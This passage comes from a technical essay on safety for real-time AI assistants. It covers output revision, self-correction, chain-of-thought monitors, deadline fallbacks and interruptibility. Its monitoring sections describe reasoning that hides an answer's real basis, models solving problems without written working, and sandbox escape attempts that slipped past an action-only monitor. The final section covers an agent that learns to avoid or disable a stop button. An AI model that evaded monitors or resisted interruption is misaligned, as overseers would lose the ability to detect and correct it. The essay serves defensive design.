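Here *y*′ⱼ is the old word, and δ is 1 if the new word matches it and 0 otherwise. The researchers set β to 0.5, which gives the old word a score of at least 0.5 and every other word a score of at most 0.5. A system that picked the best word at each step would therefore never replace the old word. The researchers' system can, because it compares longer stretches of text. An assistant shouldn't have to overcome this bonus for the old word when it needs to change "safe" to "unsafe".

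Hiding words has no such drawback, but hiding a fixed number of them works badly for some sentences. Yao and Haddow (2020), in *Dynamic Masking for Improved Stability in Online Spoken Language Translation*, note that hiding ten words leaves the screen blank until the end of a short sentence. Their system guesses how the speaker will continue, translates the sentence with and without the guess, and shows only the opening that the two translations share. With an unfinished request, an assistant could similarly draft one answer for a caller who is pregnant and one for a caller who isn't, and release only the words the drafts share.

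Yao and Haddow also object to measuring delay up to a word's final form, because a revision then counts as both flicker and delay. For safety, however, delay up to the final form is the more useful measure, since nobody should rely on advice that may still change.

A system can instead limit how far back it revises. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Stability in Simultaneous Speech Translation*, found that allowing changes to only the last three words kept normalised erasure at about 0.11 with almost no loss of quality. Allowing no changes removed flicker entirely but lowered BLEU from 26.3 to 25.1 for German and from 26.7 to 24.3 for Spanish. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunistic Decoding with Timely Correction for Simultaneous Translation*, also revised only the last few words, and changed less than 8% of the displayed text. They point out that a speech system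 can use this method because it can hold the words that may still change in a queue. Full re-translation may change a word that the listener heard long ago.

Erasure is a poor measure of how much a reader has to take in again. *Faster Re-translation Using Non-Autoregressive Model For Simultaneous Neural Machine Translation* (Han, Indurthi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a caption that begins "I live South Korea and". Adding the missing "in" gives an erasure of 3, and so does changing the place to North Carolina. The paper's alternative measure counts insertions, deletions and replacements, which gives 1 for the first change and 3 for the second.

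Neither measure captures a change of meaning. If "these two are safe together" becomes "these two are not safe together", the erasure is 2 and the edit count is 1. If the original sentence instead becomes "both medicines are safe together", the erasure is 5 and the edit count is 2, although the advice is the same. An operator should also record how often the system reverses a claim that matters for safety, and how long it displayed the wrong version.

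### Correcting speech

The psycholinguist Willem Levelt, in *Monitoring and Self-Repair in Speech* (1983), analysed 959 corrections that Dutch speakers made to their own speech while describing patterns of coloured dots. Typically, the speaker breaks off, often adds a short signal such as "uh" or "no", and then gives the repair. Levelt's main rule is that speakers stop as soon as they detect the trouble, even in the middle of a phrase.

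The listener can also tell from the repair which words it replaces. When someone says "go left at the, uh, right at the church", the structure lets the listener replace "left" with "right". "Actually, no" makes it much harder to tell what is being corrected, particularly if the assistant has just made three claims. A voice assistant should break off, signal the error and then restate the whole claim correctly, as in "No, wait. Don't take those two together."

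Levelt's speakers corrected slightly less than half of their wrong colour names, so human conversation is a guide to the form of a correction but not to how reliably a system should detect errors. An assistant also needs to track which words it has played. If it apologises for a wrong sentence that it cancelled while the sentence was still in the audio queue, the caller learns about a mistake she never heard and may wonder what else was wrong.

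### Whether a correction undoes the mistake

A mistake can keep influencing people after it has been corrected. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (*Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, 1994) gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, such as its intensity. This happened even when the correction followed almost immediately.

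Participants relied on the false report much less when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson. A plausible reason is that a bare retraction leaves the event unexplained, so people fall back on the only explanation they have. For an assistant, then, "please ignore what I just said" is a weak correction. A better one is "Don't take them together, because both thin the blood and you could bleed", which gives the caller something to replace the mistake with.

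Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020). On average, misinformation still had a small influence after it was corrected. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and worse when time had passed or the claim had been repeated. These findings favour an assistant that corrects itself within seconds, because it is the source of the claim and has had little time to repeat it. However, the studies mostly concern beliefs about news and stories, whereas a caller who has been told that some tablets are fine to take may have hung up or swallowed them before the correction comes.

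This affects how long the assistant should wait before it answers. The earlier calculation assumed that every correction which arrives in time works. With a loss of 1,000 units, a correction price of 50 and 90% of corrections arriving in time, it gave a wait of 4.0 seconds. Suppose that only 80% of callers who hear the correction act on it. The share of mistakes that still cause the full loss rises from 10% to 28%, so the average cost of a mistake is

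$$K=0.9\times 50+0.28\times 1000=325$$

and the best waiting time, 2·ln(0.05·*K*), rises to 5.6 seconds. The 80% is only an illustration, but an operator can measure the real figure by asking test users what they would do after hearing the correction.

None of this helps when the user wanted the harmful material. The only dependable protection then is to have released less of it.

### Stopping, correcting or replacing

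Whether the system should refuse, correct or withdraw depends on what the user has already received and how it could do harm. A user who has read a false claim needs to know that it was wrong, because the harm comes from believing it. Dangerous instructions do harm because the user has them, and explaining what was dangerous may only show the user which part is useful.

| What the user has received | What the system should do |
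|---|---|
| Nothing bad, because the passage is still in the buffer | Replace the passage without comment |
| A false or misleading claim | Correct it openly, and on a screen also replace or cross out the old text |
| Dangerous instructions or abuse | Stop, remove what is on the screen, and don't describe or repeat it |
| Part of a sentence that is misleading on its own | Treat it as a false claim and correct it |

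The last row matters because stopping can itself create an error. If a guardrail stops an answer after "you can take them together" but before "only if your doctor agrees", the caller receives dangerous advice, even though the full answer would have been acceptable.

Replacing visible text without a notice is the worst way to handle a false claim. A reader who has already moved on won't see the change, and one who comes back later may think she misread it. Crossing out the false sentence and putting the correction beside it avoids both problems.

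Even a silent stop, which doesn't explain what was harmful, should include a short neutral message such as "I can't continue with this answer". The message shouldn't accuse the user, and it should offer a way to rephrase the question or reach a person, because most stopped answers may be harmless. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the guardrail wrongly stops 2% of the rest, there are about 200 false alarms for every correct stop.

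If the system can't tell whether the user heard the mistake, for example because the connection dropped for a moment, it should assume she did and open the correction with the right instruction. "Don't take those two together" helps a caller who has just heard the opposite and does no harm to one who hasn't.

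## Monitoring reasoning that runs beside the output

An assistant can correct a mistake quickly only if something detects it quickly. A streaming guardrail can detect a problem only once it appears in the answer. Chain-of-thought monitoring is meant to catch it earlier by having a second system read the model's reasoning for signs of harm or deceit. This monitor is usually another language model, but it can also be a small classifier attached to the first model's internal states.

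The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, scores it by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor flags by the share of good cases that it passes, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the model's actions. Longer chains of thought were also typically easier to monitor, which is a disadvantage for an assistant that has to speak after one second of thought.

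### Before, during and after the output

If the monitor finishes before the system outputs its first word, it can prevent all the harm it detects, and the user never finds out that anything went wrong. But the user has to wait for the reasoning and the last check on it.

A monitor that runs alongside the output can stop the rest of an answer and cancel speech still in the audio queue. Its value depends on how quickly it flags a problem after the first sign of one.

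Once the answer is complete, a monitor can still trigger a correction, block a follow-up action, or alert a person. These steps can help if the answer made a false claim about two medicines, but they help very little if it gave instructions for a poisoning.

### A time budget for the monitor

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens of reasoning a second, and the monitor reads them in batches of 100 and takes 0.4 seconds to check each batch. The first batch is complete after 2 seconds, so the first verdict arrives at 2.4 seconds. If the system starts speaking at 1 second, it will have spoken for 1.4 seconds by then, which is three or four words at 150 words a minute.

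For batches of *n* tokens, a writing speed of *v* tokens a second and a checking time of *c* seconds, the first verdict arrives after

$$\frac{n}{v}+c$$

seconds. This is also the longest delay between a sign of danger and the verdict on it, which occurs when the sign is at the very start of a batch. The average delay is *n*/(2*v*) + *c*.

| Tokens per batch | First verdict | Words spoken by then | Average delay after a sign of danger | Checks on 1,500 tokens |
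|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 s | 0 | 0.6 s | 75 |
| 50 | 1.4 s | 1 | 0.9 s | 30 |
| 100 | 2.4 s | 3–4 | 1.4 s | 15 |
| 200 | 4.4 s | 8–9 | 2.4 s | 8 |

Small batches have drawbacks. With 20 tokens per batch, a new batch is ready every 0.4 seconds, so a single monitor that takes longer than that to check each one falls behind. As with a streaming guardrail, more checks mean more false alarms. Unless the software stores its earlier work, a monitor that rereads all the earlier reasoning each time processes 57,000 tokens for a 1,500-token chain, compared with 12,000 for batches of 100.

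In the three or four words it takes to say "yes, that's safe", the system could instead say "let me check that". It finishes speaking those four words at 2.6 seconds, so the neutral opening covers the wait for the first verdict without adding silence. How useful that verdict is depends on how much the first 100 tokens reveal about the answer.

### Predicting the answer from part of the reasoning

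Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, measured this on open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models harmful requests and let them finish reasoning. Then they removed sentences from the end of each chain, one at a time, and had the model write a new final answer after every cut. A chain of 60 sentences produced 60 pairs of partial reasoning and resulting answer. An automated judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

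The monitors had to predict the label from the reasoning. Some, including seven graduate students, GPT-4.1 and trained text classifiers, read the text. A linear probe instead used the model's internal activations at the end of each sentence. On a set of 60 test cases, a probe trained on just 100 examples beat both GPT-4.1 and the students. Students who had studied the same 100 examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

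The table gives F1 scores for one 7-billion-parameter model on three collections of harmful requests, with 500 tokens of reasoning.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.1% |
| ModernBERT, a trained text classifier | 43.6% | 31.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text | 52.1% | 50.9% | 55.0% |
| The benchmark's own harm detector, reading the text | 51.8% | 52.0% | 58.7% |
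| Linear probe | 69.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% |

The text readers did badly because the reasoning often suggested the opposite of what the model did. In one example, the model wrote that the task was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, but then gave harmful instructions.

The probe's lead over the best possible reader is less certain than it appears in the table. GPT-4.1-nano is a small model, and the full-size GPT-4.1 was used only in the 60-case comparison. The scores also measure how well the probe and the readers identify safe answers, not how many harmful answers the probe would miss.

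Prediction improved steadily as the probe was given more of the chain. Its F1 was about 50% with no reasoning and 75% to 80% with the full chain, which puts it in the low to mid 60s halfway through. Chan and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs about half the chain for reliable prediction, although a score in the 60s is low to be called reliable. Half of the 620 tokens budgeted for the two medicines takes 6.2 seconds to write, and a voice that started at 1 second has said 13 words by then. With a 1,500-token chain, the voice has said 35 words by the halfway point. A faster monitor can't shorten this wait, because the model must first write that half of the chain.

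A score of 50% before any reasoning is well above the 27% from guessing in the main StrongReject test, so a good part of the prediction is probably based on the request alone. Probes trained on complete chains also worked well on partial ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model largely settles on its final stance early and later reasoning mostly elaborates on it. Ri and colleagues similarly found that most answers to the same partial chain already agreed after 20% of the reasoning.

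These models had received extra training in mathematics and science without further safety training, and the only behaviour tested was refusal.

### Checking each step

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the monitor. Unlike a probe, which produces only a number, this monitor explains each alarm. It runs in parallel with the reasoning model and starts a check whenever that model finishes a paragraph. The monitor receives the original question and all the reasoning so far, and returns a verdict, the type of error, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty passage and a short explanation. If it finds an error, the software stops the reasoning model.

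This monitor looks for faulty reasoning, not harmful content. Its instructions list nine types of error, including misread questions, wrong calculations and endless loops. The best version, based on Gemini-3-Flash, located the first faulty step in 87.1% of 450 flawed chains. Without the list of error types, the same model's accuracy fell to 63.1% overall and from 94% to 2% on loops. On 193 correct chains, it raised two false alarms.

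In the weakest result, the Gemini monitor located the error only 42% of the time when a model silently dropped one of the conditions in a question. This result matters most for the caller with two medicines. If she has mentioned that she is pregnant and the model drops that fact, its later reasoning may still look sound. A monitor for medical calls would probably do better with an explicit list of the caller's facts to compare with each step.

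The monitor added about 4% to the total response time in one test against an attack that plants misleading reasoning. That figure doesn't measure the delay between a faulty step and the stop signal, which depends on paragraph length. In one case, a model got stuck in a loop without starting a new paragraph. The monitor received nothing until the loop ended, and the total time rose from 41.9 seconds to 50.1. A live system should therefore start a check after a fixed number of tokens as well as at paragraph breaks.

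*SFCoT* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks each reasoning step for harmful content. It combines three scores: one from a list of sensitive words, one from a small language model, and one that considers the step in the context of the whole chain. If a step is clearly unsafe, the system stops the reasoning. If a step is borderline, the system paraphrases it several times and scores each version. Large differences between these scores suggest that the wording is hiding harmful content, so the system rewrites the step.

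Of 195 disguised harmful requests to Qwen3-8B, 115 succeeded without protection, 88 with a filter on the final answer, and 24 with SFCoT. The filter was a weak comparison, since it stopped fewer than a quarter of the attacks that succeeded without it. SFCoT also lowered the model's score on GSM8K's school word problems from 89.8% to 82.7%, probably because it interfered with a lot of harmless reasoning. Pan and colleagues suggest that some benchmark questions contain safety risks, but that seems unlikely to explain a seven-point drop on school mathematics.

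Rewriting a reasoning step works only if the answer hasn't used it yet. If the assistant has already said something based on the old version, the rewrite corrects the reasoning, but the caller is still misinformed. After any rewrite, the software should therefore recheck everything the assistant has said since the model first wrote that step.

### When the reasoning and the answer differ in safety

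A monitor can also read the reasoning correctly but misjudge the answer. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 reasoning models and scored the reasoning and the answer separately for 20 kinds of harm. They call it a leak when seriously harmful reasoning comes before a safe answer, and an escape when harmless-looking reasoning comes before a seriously harmful one. In one leak, a model asked about poisoning food considered doses and ways to hide the taste, then refused.

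| Model | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Gemini-Flash-3 | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |

An escape is an attack that the monitor misses. A leak is a false alarm unless the user can see the reasoning, in which case it is a real exposure. Stopping the model during a leak may also cut off a refusal it was about to give, so the system needs a prepared refusal to show instead.

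Both rates are below 1% for most of the models, but they are shares of all prompts, and most prompts led to nothing seriously harmful at either stage. An operator would want to know the share of harmful answers that were escapes, which could be much larger. The low rates therefore don't necessarily contradict Chan and colleagues' finding that reasoning is a poor guide to the answer. Chan and colleagues also used models that were unusually likely to comply, and classified every answer as safe or unsafe instead of counting only severe cases.

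### Reasoning written after the words

The case for monitoring rests on the assumption that the answer depends on the written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call monitoring reasoning in human language a promising but imperfect opportunity, and warn that it may be fragile. The paper's unusually broad group of contributors includes researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the main reason for optimism, which is that a model can't solve sufficiently hard tasks without writing down its working, so the working must reveal something about how it reached the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring to work, one of which is that the reasoning exists and is necessary.

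An assistant that starts answering before it finishes reasoning breaks this condition for its opening words. Suppose it says "yes" after 70 tokens of reasoning and then writes another 1,430 tokens of reasoning. Those later tokens can't have influenced the "yes", so a monitor that reads the whole chain to explain that word is reading mostly text that played no part in producing it.

The later reasoning may also be biased. If the model's output is included in its context, an answer such as "yes" becomes part of the text it continues from, and the most likely continuation is one that justifies that answer. This seems not to have been tested directly. In the closest evidence, Chan and colleagues suggest that later reasoning mostly elaborates on an early decision, but the model in their experiments had not yet output its decision. The effect could be stronger once it has.

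Time pressure can keep evidence of a problem out of the chain of thought. A model with 50 tokens to think may never write the step that would reveal the problem. If its thinking is cut off, it may continue reasoning in the answer, where a monitor that reads only the chain of thought won't find it.

Later reasoning is still useful for monitoring the rest of the answer, which depends on it. In the two-stream design, most of the harmful responses copied details that the thinker had already written, so a monitor reading the thinker's text could have found them. Later reasoning can also expose a mistake in the opening words, and an alarm at that point is much more informative than no alarm.

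To see why, suppose 10% of early answers are wrong. Because the model tends to defend what it has said, its later reasoning triggers an alarm for only 40% of the wrong answers, and for 1% of the right ones. After an alarm, the chance that the answer is wrong is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.40}{0.10\times0.40+0.90\times0.01}\approx 82\%$$

so the assistant should stop and correct itself. If there is no alarm, the chance of a mistake falls only from 10% to 6.3%. Had the reasoning come first and triggered an alarm for 90% of the wrong answers, the absence of an alarm would have reduced it to 1.1%. These rates are invented, but operators can measure their own by comparing alarms with answers that people have checked.

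### Necessary reasoning can still hide things

Waiting for the reasoning doesn't guarantee that it is informative. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier monitoring failures came from tasks where the model didn't need its reasoning and merely rationalised an answer it had already computed. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested whether monitoring works when the model does need its reasoning, using tasks such as difficult medical diagnoses.

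They compared a model's answers to a case with and without a particular detail, such as the patient's sex. If the model reaches the correct diagnosis with probability *p*₁ when the detail is present and *p*₀ when it is absent, then the detail must have influenced at least

$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct answers. The monitorability score is the share of correct answers whose reasoning mentions the influence, divided by *R* and capped at 1. For example, if the detail raises the success rate from 40% to 50%, *R* is 20%. If only 2% of the correct answers mention its influence, the score is 0.1.

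To rule out rationalisation, the researchers separately examined cases that the model got right less than 1% of the time without reasoning. In those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

This shows how an influence can bypass the text, though it isn't evidence of models hiding misconduct, because using a patient's sex in a diagnosis is legitimate. For instance, a model may need to write out its conversion of laboratory values, while another detail changes the decision in a single step of computation. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the harmful part of the reasoning needs many consecutive steps.

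Monitoring a model's written reasoning would be useful against a long, deliberate plan but much less useful for the decisions a live assistant makes first. A model can accept a request or say that two medicines are safe together in one word, without writing any reasoning beforehand.

### What newer models leave unwritten

Models are also getting better at solving hard problems without written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

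OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better, or that have certain changes to their architecture, can do more without writing down their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra is less monitorable than earlier models. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

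In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were bad at following instructions about what to put in their reasoning, which suggests that they would also struggle to hide something on purpose. AISI found newer models better at leaving out specified content, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. That offers little reassurance about a live assistant, because its reasoning runs to a few hundred tokens.

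Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. The method helped monitors and probes predict unsafe answers, including in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. However, the same reward could backfire in a system that speaks before it has finished reasoning, because reasoning that only repeats the output also carries a lot of information about it. Designers should reward only reasoning that comes before the corresponding output.

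Monitoring only a model's actions isn't a safe alternative to monitoring its reasoning. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out got past a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version lacked the model's usual safeguards but still refused to try in 64% of runs. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

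### Setting up the monitor

When an assistant talks while it thinks, the most useful reasoning to monitor is what comes before it first commits to an answer or action. It should therefore say only neutral phrases until the monitor has processed the model's opening assessment of the request. An operator with access to the model's internals can add a probe, which needs no separate reading time, and use the slower language-model monitor when the probe's result is uncertain.

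The software should also record when the model wrote each reasoning token and when the user received each word. Without those times, someone investigating an incident could easily mistake a later justification for the reasoning that led to the output. If the model wrote only a few dozen reasoning tokens before an important claim, the operator should treat that claim as unmonitored, however thorough the later reasoning looks, and either hold the claim back or use another check.

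The 620 tokens of reasoning about the caller's question take 12.4 seconds. If the monitor checks the last batch before the assistant says whether the medicines are safe together, it finishes at 12.8 seconds, and the assistant needs one more word of filler.

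## Acting under a deadline

So far, the assistant has only talked to the caller with two medicines. If it can also order a refill or cancel a prescription, an early mistake changes something outside the conversation, and a spoken correction may not undo it. Waiting also has consequences, because while a model thinks, a car keeps moving, a chemical reaction continues, or somebody else takes the last free appointment.

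Doing nothing is therefore also a choice, and designers have to decide in advance what the system will do if the model misses its deadline. Research on language models mostly measures how many points a late answer loses. Engineers who build aircraft and cars have worked for much longer on preventing late answers from causing accidents.

### Games that don't pause

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye et al., 2025) introduced the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that keep running whether or not the agent has finished thinking. In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic. In Snake, it eats apples that appear and vanish, and it can trap itself more easily as its body grows. In Overcooked, it prepares meals with a scripted partner that acts independently.

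The games measure time in tokens, so the results don't depend on the speed of the hardware. A game advances one step whenever the agent has had time to generate a set number of tokens, from 32,000 at the lowest time pressure to 4,000 at the highest. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default. In Freeway and Snake the agent keeps moving in the same direction, and in Overcooked it stands idle. The researchers also varied the difficulty by lengthening the road crossing, adding obstacles for the snake or extending the kitchen counter.

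The paper compares three designs. The reactive agent, based on DeepSeek's V3 model, chooses one action per step within a token limit. The planning agent uses DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which thinks for as long as it needs and then issues a series of moves. AgileThinker runs both models at once. Its planner reasons continuously. Towards the end of each step, the reactive model receives the latest game state and what the planner has written so far, then picks an action.

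The table gives average scores across the three games, where 1 is the best possible. The difficulty tests allowed 8,000 tokens per step, and the time-pressure tests used medium difficulty.

| Agent | Easy games | Hard games | 32,000 tokens per step | 4,000 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.89 | 0.15 | – | – |
| Planning | – | – | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

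The reactive agent scored almost the same regardless of time pressure, but it planned badly. In one game of Snake, it went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three steps later. The planning agent recognised that trap but crashed into a wall because it was still reasoning about a position the snake had already left. AgileThinker avoided both mistakes because the planner's warning about the trap was still useful after the board had changed.

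R1 performed poorly as a reactive agent when its reasoning was cut off at the limit. It scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3, mostly because the truncated runs produced no usable action.

These deadlines are very long for a system acting in the physical world. At 50 tokens a second, generating 4,000 tokens takes 80 seconds and generating 32,000 takes almost 11 minutes.

### Training against a running clock

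Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, blame part of the problem on training, in which the world normally waits for the agent to act. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on versions of Frogger (another road-crossing game) and Snake, with three changes:

1. The game keeps running during training, so the model loses opportunities when it thinks for too long.
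2. The software adds each new state of the game to the model's context while the model is still reasoning. Otherwise the model may finish a plan for a situation that no longer exists.
3. The clock starts slowly and speeds up. Training begins with 1,600 tokens per step and, for the hardest setting, ends with 50.

At 50 tokens a second, that last setting allows one second per step, which is as long as the caller will wait. The next table shows how much each change added in Snake. The model never trained on the new task.

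| Training | Practised tasks, 200 tokens | Practised tasks, 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World pauses | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| World keeps running | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| … and new states arrive mid-reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| … and the clock speeds up gradually | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The gradual clock added 25 points on practised tasks at the fastest speed, but only 3 on the new task. That is discouraging for safety, since many accidents presumably happen when there is only a second to respond to something unfamiliar.

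Across both games, the fully trained model lost 18% of its reward on practised tasks when the token limit fell from 400 to 50. AgileThinker lost 60%, and a model trained in a paused world lost at least 97%. AgileThinker's result doesn't contradict the earlier study, because here it ran on a 4-billion-parameter model and had between a tenth and an eightieth of the shortest time that Wen and colleagues allowed.

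### What the scores leave out

Both studies measure success at the task, which can hide accidents. In Wen and colleagues' Freeway, an agent hit by a car goes back to the start. The score counts only the steps the agent takes to cross, so a collision affects it only by delaying the agent. In Snake, an agent that eats ten apples and crashes scores higher than one that eats eight and survives. Readers can't tell from a score of 0.58 how often an agent crashed or how badly.

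This matters even more when such scores become training rewards. Schneider and colleagues want agents to act quickly when delay is harmful and to reason longer when the benefit justifies it. That aim is sensible if the reward includes the harm from mistakes. If the reward counts a collision only as lost time, training could teach the agent to accept collisions whenever doing so saves enough time elsewhere.

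The studies provide good evidence for one safety rule, which is to check a plan against the current state of the world before carrying it out. They also show that the outcome depends heavily on the default action, which the system takes when it misses a deadline. Continuing in the same direction is fine on an empty road, but it is fatal in the game Snake when the snake is facing a wall. A better model will miss fewer deadlines but will still miss some, so the default action will still matter.

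### A simple controller in reserve

Aircraft designers had a similar problem long before language models. They needed to use their most capable control software even though it was often too complex to verify. Runtime assurance lets such software operate under a monitor that can replace it with something simpler.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. It has three parts:

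- **A complex controller** performs well and normally has control, but nobody can prove that it is safe.
- **A simple controller** performs less well, but engineers can verify it.
- **A decision module** monitors the state of the system and the clock, and hands control to the simple controller when necessary.

Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller used control laws from the older 747.

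The decision module has to keep the system inside a safe region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still prevent an accident. A car travelling at motorway speed ten metres from a wall has already left the safe region, even though it hasn't crashed yet. The module must therefore switch to the simple controller before the system leaves the region, allowing for the time that switching takes.

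The US Air Force uses this principle in the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the autopilot levelled the wings and pulled up. When that path is about to meet the ground on a stored terrain map, the autopilot takes over. The system is designed to wait until almost the last moment, because unnecessary takeovers would interfere with the pilot.

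This approach suits language models because the safety argument doesn't depend on the complex controller. The decision module only has to detect that the system is close to leaving the safe region, even if the model is late, mistaken or under an attacker's influence. But the module must not rely on the model's description of the situation, or one error could disable both. It should also return control to the model only when the system is well inside the safe region again, or control may switch back and forth at the boundary.

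### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

Suppose a delivery van is travelling at 20 metres a second towards a blocked lane 100 metres ahead. A model needs three seconds to work out whether the van can go around. The fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes take effect half a second after the decision module switches to it.

If *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *δ* the switching delay and *a* the braking rate, the model can keep thinking only while

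$$d > v\,\delta+\frac{v^2}{2a}=10+40=50\ \text{metres}$$

The van reaches that point after 2.5 seconds, when a model that writes 50 tokens a second has produced 125 of them. The module has to switch then, even though the answer is only half a second away. If it waits for the answer and the answer is to stop, the van hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{20^2-2\times5\times30}=10\ \text{metres a second}$$

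which is 36 kilometres an hour. Even a quarter of a second's delay means an impact at 7 metres a second. The stopping rule for conversation assumed that each second of delay adds the same loss. Here, delay costs almost nothing for 2.5 seconds and then becomes dangerous very quickly.

The time between the monitor's checks also matters. If it checks the van's position once a second, it has to switch at second 2, because second 3 will be too late.

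The van can also brake gently to give the model more time to think. Braking at 1 metre per second squared during this time moves the latest moment for the switch from 2.5 seconds to about 3.6. The model can then finish, and if it finds a way around, the van has lost only a little speed. An action like this, which is easy to undo and leaves more options open, is often a better response to uncertainty than carrying on or stopping abruptly.

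The same calculation applies to the automated laboratory's 35-second deadline. If stopping the reaction takes four seconds and switching takes one, the model's real deadline is 30 seconds.

### When stopping isn't safe

In automated driving, the goal of the fallback is called a minimal risk condition. SAE International's standard J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At Level 4, where the car drives itself within set limits, the car must reach this condition without human help.

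The word "minimal" matters because a stopped car can still be in danger or cause harm. Stopping in the lane is quick, but another car may hit the stopped car from behind. Pulling over is usually safer, but it takes longer and requires the car to detect what is around it.

In October 2023, a vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after many collisions, but it was harmful in this one. If a fallback depends on a correct reading of the situation, it can fail when the system it is meant to replace fails.

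Software agents rarely have a fallback as simple as braking. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in both places and others in neither. Its fallback might be to restore the original records, and it needs enough time to finish doing so. A safe region is also much harder to define for an agent that can send emails and run commands than for a van, where speed and distance cover most of the danger. Simplex can therefore protect against hazards that engineers have specified, such as spending more than a set amount, but it can't make an open-ended agent safe in general.

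### An operator with a stop button

Sometimes a person notices a problem that no monitor was checking for, but the van's deadline still applies. An operator who needs two seconds to react would have to spot the blocked lane within the first half second.

Stopping an agent that learns from experience can also change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing for the trip. A trip outside is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside even in good weather, although the operator only wanted to protect it from rain.

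A more capable agent might learn to disable the button. To prevent this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. In a situation *h*, the agent chooses action *a* with probability

$$\theta I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\bigl(1-\theta I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

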